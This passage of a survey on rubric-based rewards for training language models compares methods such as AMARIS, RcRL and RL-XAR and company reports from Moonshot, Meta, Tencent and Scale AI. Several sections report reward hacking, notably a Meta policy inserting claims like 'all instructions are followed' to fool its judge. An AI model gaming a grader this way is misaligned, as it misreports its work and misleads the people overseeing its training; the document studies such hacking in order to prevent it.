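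Wu and colleagues argue that methods like these discard useful history, because they base each change on the current responses alone. Their system, AMARIS, keeps a record of the whole run. At each step, one model examines individual responses for signs of reward hacking and weaknesses in the rubric. Another model summarises the findings, retrieves recent summaries and similar cases from earlier in training, and can then add, delete, reword, merge, split or reweight criteria. These edits are meant to close gaps the policy is exploiting, or to raise the standard once it has mastered the current criteria. Otherwise the rubric can stay as it is.

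The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy for up to 400 steps with GPT-OSS-120B as judge and GPT-5.1 as editor. They tried one rubric shared by all prompts and a separate rubric for each prompt. The table compares both with the strongest other method on each test.

| Test | Before training | Best other method | AMARIS, shared rubric | AMARIS, rubric per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 35.0 | 38.8 | 41.1 | 41.6 |
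| HealthBench | 22.7 | 33.0 | 35.6 | 36.0 |
| IFBench | 28.2 | 35.0 | 36.4 | 37.2 |
| WritingBench | 45.2 | 56.9 | 60.4 | 59.8 |

The shared rubric did nearly as well as separate ones, and slightly better on WritingBench. This is surprising because Gunjal and colleagues found generic criteria much less effective than instance-specific ones. Those generic criteria stayed the same throughout training, so generic criteria may work better when a person or model keeps adjusting them to the policy's current faults.

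The leads over other methods are modest. A 2.8-point lead on GPQA-Diamond is between five and six of its 198 questions. The researchers evaluated each finished policy five times but didn't measure how much results vary between training runs. The edits may also have passed on some of GPT-5.1's knowledge, so the gains may not come entirely from closing gaps in the rubric.

### Introducing one criterion at a time

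Motwani and colleagues' experiments with single criteria suggested another approach, which is to change the emphasis before the policy has trained too long on one criterion. In Rubric Curriculum RL (RcRL), training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. A frozen copy of the starting model judges the responses by comparing them in pairs on each criterion. Let $v_i^{(m)}$ be the share of the other responses in the group that response $i$ beats on criterion $m$. Once $k$ criteria are in use, with $k>1$, the reward is

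$$R_i=\frac12\,v_i^{(k)}+\frac{1}{2(k-1)}\sum_{m=1}^{k-1}v_i^{(m)}.$$

The newest criterion always gets half the weight. With 13 criteria, each of the other 12 gets about 4%.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on short stories and separately on HealthBench, where they added a criterion every 50 steps. For stories, the table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to the untrained model's. For HealthBench, it shows the improvement over the untrained model.

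| Training | Stories: win rate | HealthBench: improvement |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria at once, separate scores | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| All criteria at once, pairwise comparisons | 69.6% | – |
| Criteria added gradually, separate scores | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Criteria added gradually, pairwise comparisons | 73.9% | 14.6% |
| Instance-specific rubrics | – | 13.5% |

For stories, most of the gain came from comparing responses in pairs, and adding criteria gradually helped only when combined with those comparisons. On HealthBench, adding criteria gradually accounted for most of the gain. The researchers suggest that separate scores work better there because health criteria are easier to verify. They built the 13 health criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, so this test can't show whether the answers improved in ways those rubrics omit.

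The stories provide better evidence. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs and preferred the RcRL policy's stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. Only GPT-5.2 compared RcRL with training on a fixed rubric, and it preferred the RcRL policy 71.4% of the time. Across five training runs, the RcRL policies' win rate rose to about 75% by step 1,300, while the fixed-rubric policies' win rate levelled off between 55% and 65%.

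A better story doesn't necessarily get a better rubric score. On another writing test, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the RcRL policy's stories over the untrained model's in 59.2% of comparisons but gave them a slightly lower average rubric score (40.0 versus 40.8).

RcRL changes when each criterion starts to count and how much weight it gets, but it doesn't identify criteria missing from the list. These changes seem to prevent the policy from sacrificing too much for any one criterion. Randomly omitting criteria, as in *Rubric Dropout*, has a similar aim. Motwani and colleagues found that random omission raised the story win rate from 57.5% to 65.7%.

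### Learning from what experts leave out

Good writers omit things deliberately, so an expert's text can reveal when a rubric requires too much. In Meta's experiment with paper sections, GPT-5.6 wrote standard rubrics, and a judge using them always scored the AI-written section higher than the published one. Without a rubric, the judges sometimes preferred the published section. Meta's researchers found that the rubrics penalised deliberate omissions and rewarded the model for breadth and fluency.

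Reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics (RL-XAR), presented as a remedy in September 2026, revises the instructions for writing rubrics until the resulting rubrics score expert passages above the model's. It then trains the model on those rubrics and repeats the process with the model's improved writing. In an early test with 52 paper sections, expert passages from held-out papers initially scored 4.2 points below the model's, but scored 2.76 points above them after seven rounds of revising the instructions. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) later included the method in a wider programme for training AI research agents to work with people.

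The researchers used 2,243 sections from 561 papers to train Qwen3.5-27B, with a larger Qwen model as judge. They also trained the 27B model to write stories and Wikipedia articles. GPT-5.6 graded the results on a scale where expert writing scores 10.

| Task | Before training | After training | Human preferences, trained to untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | – | 9.6 | 16 to 2 |
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 19 to 1 |
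| Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | – |

The human evaluation had 38 judgements. In 18 of them, the researchers assessed sections written for their own papers, without knowing which model had produced each one. As authors, they were well placed to recognise a good section, but they had also developed the method and may have favoured the qualities it rewards. Novaknown reports that Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced that the team had "solved the AI slop problem". The results don't support that, particularly for Wikipedia articles, where GPT-5.6's articles scored 7.9 and the trained model's scored 4.0. Meta partly blames the Qwen judge for that result.

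The high scores come from the method's own rubrics, so they are weaker evidence than the human preferences. Revising a rubric until it favours expert writing could produce criteria that reward superficial habits of human authors instead of quality. The human preferences make this less likely, but people compared the trained model only with the untrained one. Comparing the trained model with one trained on standard rubrics would show how much the expert passages contributed.

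### Whether a changing rubric is still a standard

The main advantage of rubrics over preference labels is that people can read the criteria and object to them. RubricArmor keeps this advantage because it revises the rubric only before training, so a person can review the final criteria. RcRL also keeps it because its criteria and their schedule are fixed in advance.

Rubrics that a model edits during training are harder to inspect. AMARIS saves every edit and the reasons for it, so a developer can see exactly what the policy was rewarded for at any step. But even its shared rubric can change at each of 400 steps, and separate rubrics for thousands of prompts would create far more versions than anyone could review. People can check the record afterwards, but they can't approve each criterion before it affects the policy.

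The editing model also does part of the rubric author's work, because it classifies changes in the policy's behaviour as faults or improvements. The standard therefore depends partly on that model's judgements, and partly on the policy, whose responses prompt the edits. In Mei and colleagues' experiment, performance collapsed after a policy had written its own rubrics for several rounds, which shows the danger of giving the policy too much influence.

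*MetaRubric* (2026) limits these changes. It revises criteria and their weights in response to the policy's errors but preserves what the initial rubric was meant to require. This prevents the editor from dropping an essential requirement, such as a safety warning, just because it no longer distinguishes between responses, but it could also preserve a mistake in the original requirements.

Changing the rubric also makes the training reward harder to interpret. If the average reward falls from 0.8 to 0.7 after an edit, the answers may have become worse or the criteria stricter. Developers can tell which by using a separate, fixed rubric to score answers from before and after the edit. That rubric may also leave things out, so experts would still need to compare some whole answers without it.

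## What companies report from their own training

Most of the experiments described so far trained fairly small models and tried to change one thing at a time. Companies also use rubrics to train much larger models and commercial products. Their reports show which methods developers trust with an expensive model and which problems they encountered. The reports are weaker evidence of how much the rubrics helped, because a company usually changes many things between versions.

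DeepSeek and Xiaomi seem to use rubric-guided, generative or programmatic rewards. Weng and colleagues, some of whom work at a China Telecom lab, cite the two companies' technical reports as signs that such rewards are practical at large scale, but they don't specify which company uses which kind.

### A model that ranks its own answers

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. For mathematics and code, Moonshot based the rewards on answer checks and software tests. For creative writing and open-ended questions, it used a "self-critique rubric reward", in which K2 wrote several responses to a prompt, then compared them in pairs and ranked them according to rubrics.

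The core rubrics describe general values, such as answering fully without unnecessary detail and not flattering the user. Moonshot's data team wrote others for particular kinds of instruction. Developers could make a rubric mandatory, but otherwise the critic decided how much weight to give it. Leaving the weighting to the critic makes it hard to trace a low rank to one criterion, as with implicit aggregation.

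A model that judges itself may fail to notice its own mistakes. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, a policy trained with its own starting model as judge got worse. Moonshot tried to prevent this by continuing to train K2's critic during reinforcement learning. The critic had first learned to judge from preference data, and Moonshot then kept updating it using K2's responses to prompts with verifiable rewards. If a program finds that only one of two solutions is correct, for example, the critic can learn to prefer that one. The method relies on better judgement on such tasks carrying over to tasks with no answer key, which is plausible for spotting a faulty argument but less so for judging whether a story is moving.

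Moonshot also wrote two rules against reward hacking. A response must not begin by praising the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is a good response. Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may favour confident answers even when the question is ambiguous, and attributes this partly to rules against disclaimers and hedging. Neither published rule mentions hedging, so the critic may have applied the rules more broadly than they are worded, or the published version may be incomplete.

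In July 2025, the finished K2 model ranked fifth overall, and first among open models, on a public leaderboard based on people's blind votes. On Moonshot's own Chinese-language test, its answers beat ChatGPT-4o's 65.4% of the time and lost 17.0%. But these results reflect all of K2's training, which also used rubrics to select data. For fine-tuning on tool use, a judge kept only the simulated sessions that met their task's rubric.

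The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a wider use of judges, which scored chat, coding, search and the creation of artifacts. These scores supplemented the verified rewards. For example, a program can check whether code works, while a judge assesses whether the result looks good and has the right level of detail. Moonshot used several alternative rubrics so that the policy couldn't raise its reward by exploiting just one. K2.5 also trained on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, so an improvement over K2 could have many causes.

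Isolating the rubric's effect would require training the same model with and without it. Weng and colleagues did this for a 7-billion-parameter model but compared their larger models only with the starting models. Their reward, which combined a rubric, a holistic rating and code, raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average on five tests from 60.7 to 65.4. This suggests that the combined reward also works on larger models, but it doesn't show that the rubric was responsible for the gain.

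### Instruction following at Meta

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the more detailed company experiments. Meta wanted its models to follow long instructions, remember requirements from earlier in a conversation, and obey the system prompt, which sets general rules for it. Experts hired through the data vendor Surge wrote 1,645 test conversations and a rubric for each. They kept only conversations in which a model had failed to follow the instructions.

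Meta trained three models starting from Llama 4 Maverick. One was trained on thousands of expert examples to write rubrics, another was trained on experts' verdicts to judge responses, and the third was the policy. Training raised the judge's F1 on held-out human labels from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as that of OpenAI's o3-mini.

The policy received a reward of 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise. After training, it met every criterion in 58.1% of the test conversations, compared with 51.4% before. On MultiChallenge, a separate test of long conversations, its score rose from 37.4 to 40.3, a gain of about 8 of the 273 prompts. On IFEval, the score rose only from 89.9 to 90.0, though there was little room for improvement.

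The judge in the AdvancedIF test was o3-mini, not the model that supplied the training rewards, so the gain doesn't depend on one judge's mistakes. But Surge also supplied the training prompts and the examples that taught Meta's models to write and apply rubrics. The policy may partly have learned what Surge's experts tend to ask for, which would explain why the gain was largest on their test. The study by He and colleagues didn't include a policy trained on preference labels or holistic ratings for comparison.

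They did compare three ways of calculating the reward.

| Reward | Complex instructions | Earlier turns | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All or nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Share of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Half of each | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 52.8 |

He and colleagues report an average of 55.7 for the mixed reward, which puts it second, but its three scores average 52.8, which would put it last. Either the reported average or one of the scores must be wrong. The test also counts only responses that meet every criterion, which favors the strict reward. Even so, partial credit scored 8 points higher on requirements from earlier turns, so the results don't show that strict rewards are always better.

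### The same trick at two companies

In early experiments at Meta by He and colleagues, the policy added sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge into giving credit. The researchers then added two criteria to every rubric. One requires a clean response without artifacts such as long self-evaluations, and the other requires that the last sentence not be cut off. Because the reward was all or nothing, a response that failed either criterion earned no reward. Under a weighted sum, it could have offset the failure by meeting other criteria.

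He and colleagues write that the criteria "fully address" the problem, but they support this with examples rather than a count of how often the policy still tried the trick. The evidence that the trick is common is better. Moonshot banned self-justification in K2's responses and added a separate check for false claims of having followed instructions. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* also reports such claims in a policy trained with a pairwise reward model. A developer on a similar project could reasonably include a criterion against them from the beginning.

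He and colleagues contrast their work with *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues at Ant Group, August 2025), which they describe as mainly using synthetic rubrics to train relatively small models on general tasks.

### Checking the judge for noise

*Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of frontier models, describes a test that developers can run before using a judge's scores as rewards. A judge may score the same response differently each time, so some of the spread in scores within a group of responses is noise. The developers measure this noise on a fixed sample of prompts and compare it with the differences between responses.

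The test matters because GRPO's rescaling can turn small score differences into large advantages, even when those differences are only noise. A judge that scores consistently can still be wrong, so the developers also calibrate the rewards against subject-matter experts' preferences.

The first stage of training rewards completeness, measured by how many required and helpful rubric items a response covers. The second stage also rewards the relevance of each sentence, which should discourage the padding that rewarding coverage can cause.

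### Search results at Tencent

Tencent's Yuanbao Search answers questions by giving a language model a small set of web documents. In *From Relevance to Utility*, Lu, Zou and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train the models that find those documents. They didn't train the model that writes the answer.

Tencent's system has three language models answer a query using live web searches, then extracts criteria from their answers. It then makes the criteria more specific by examining the top 15 documents from the existing search engine. The criteria cover both the information that the set of documents should contain (positive criteria) and the defects it should avoid (negative criteria).

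A retrieval model selects about a thousand documents, a ranking model reduces them to about twenty, and a selection model chooses the final three to eight. The first two learn from labels that a small model assigns to individual documents using the rubrics. Only the selection model trains by reinforcement learning on a rubric score for the whole set. For each query it makes eight selections, and GRPO reinforces those that score above average. For the other selections, the model learns to imitate the best one in the group, so training doesn't penalise every choice in a poor selection.

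Lu and colleagues report that the full system improved answer quality by 8.52%. Annotators compared new and old answers to 1,000 queries without knowing which system had produced which, and the figure is the percentage of comparisons the new answers won minus the percentage they lost. For example, if 30% of the new answers were better, 21.5% were worse and the rest were equally good, the result would be 8.5%. With those proportions, the sampling error would be about 4 points in either direction.

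This is still valuable evidence because people, rather than a rubric-trained judge, evaluated answers to real queries. But Tencent compared the new system with its previous one, which was trained on different data as well as without rubrics. In separate tests, the new selection model gained 4.82%, the ranking model 3.94% and the retrieval model 0.40%. Lu and colleagues attribute the ranking gain partly to a larger underlying model, although they describe both the old and new rankers as having 4 billion parameters. They also call the retrieval gain statistically significant. If that test also used 1,000 queries, the lead was only four queries, which would be significant only if nearly all the other answers tied.

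Reinforcement learning may have added little to what supervised fine-tuning achieved. On a 10-point measure of how useful the chosen documents were, the old selection model scored 9.45. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's choices raised this to 9.70, and the full method reached 9.73. GRPO without the fine-tuning step scored 9.68. The rubrics also shaped the fine-tuning examples, so they could still have helped, but most of the gain didn't require using them as a reward.

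Lu and colleagues also tested which parts of the rubric mattered. A judge compared 2,000 pairs of document sets, and the table shows how often it agreed with people about which set was better.

| Judge's instructions | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Full rubric | 79.3% |
| Without weights | 79.0% |
| Criteria from one model instead of three | 77.7% |
| Without specific criteria based on the top 15 documents | 74.3% |
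| Without negative criteria | 72.8% |
| No rubric | 68.7% |

As in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the weights hardly mattered. Negative criteria mattered most, but removing pitfalls from medical rubrics had made no difference or had helped. One likely reason is that Tencent's system writes its negative criteria after seeing real search results, so they can describe defects that occur in practice. However, this test measured agreement with people, and Tencent didn't retrain the search models on each version.

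### Tool use at Scale AI

Rubrics can also reward agents that use software tools over many steps. In *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, Dumitru, Rane and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 3,000 tasks involving tools such as calendars, email and customer databases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each attempt, and the reward was the share of essential criteria the attempt met.

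In one sample attempt, the agent has to analyse a company's customer support records. It takes the right steps to look up the author of a comment, but then searches a stock-price tool for customer feedback and wrongly reports that billing requests have fallen by 100%. A rubric can credit the correct steps, whereas the agent would receive no reward if only fully solving the task counted.

Dumitru and colleagues tested the agent on MCP Atlas, a benchmark that also uses rubrics. The share of tasks on which it scored at least 0.75 rose from 7.7% to 17.3%. Coverage, which they define as the share of rubric items the model addresses at all, rose from 23.5% to 30.4%. They take the larger relative gain in the pass rate as a sign of better work on each item. But a pass rate can more than double after a modest average improvement if many tasks were just below the threshold.

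Dumitru and colleagues argue that an all-or-nothing reward would have given most training batches no signal. They didn't test this, but if every attempt had a 7.7% chance of success, all eight attempts in a group would fail 53% of the time. At Meta, the starting model already met every criterion in about half the test conversations, so an all-or-nothing reward was more practical there. Together, these results suggest that partial credit is most useful when the model rarely succeeds.

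Scale's results don't show how much of the agent's gain came from the rubric, because Scale compared the trained model only with the untrained one. The researchers also found that shortening the tools' output, limiting the number of steps and relaxing validation made a significant difference. Some of the improvement came from the agent learning to stop by itself, which a program could have rewarded without a rubric. Before training, the agent often ran out of steps without declaring the task finished, and afterwards it usually stopped on its own.

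### The companies that supply rubrics

Scale AI sells training data, so it benefits when developers believe that rubrics are worth buying. The report on tool use lists the value of high-quality datasets as its first lesson, although the experiment used only Scale's dataset. It ends by inviting readers interested in the dataset to contact the company.

Scale's researchers also wrote several of the main papers on rubric rewards, including the study by Gunjal and colleagues that helped establish the method. But some of their published results don't help sales. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics written by a model trained a policy about as well as rubrics written by physicians. In the most critical study, by Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale, a panel given no rubric usually preferred the untrained model's medical answers. A customer could conclude from that study that rubrics are risky,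 or that it needs better ones, which a data company could sell it.

Rubrics can require a lot of expert work. AdvancedIF's test alone contains about 12,400 human-written criteria, each reviewed several times. To limit this work, Meta bought thousands of rubrics from experts, trained a model on them, and had that model write the rubrics for the policy's training. Meta also used about 19,000 prompts to train its judge.

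Companies don't always publish the rubrics they use. Meta released the AdvancedIF test. Moonshot published K2's core rubrics and its two rules against reward hacking, but not the rubrics its data team wrote for particular instructions. Outsiders can see from the published text that K2's training may discourage expressions of doubt, but they can't check the unpublished rubrics for similar problems.
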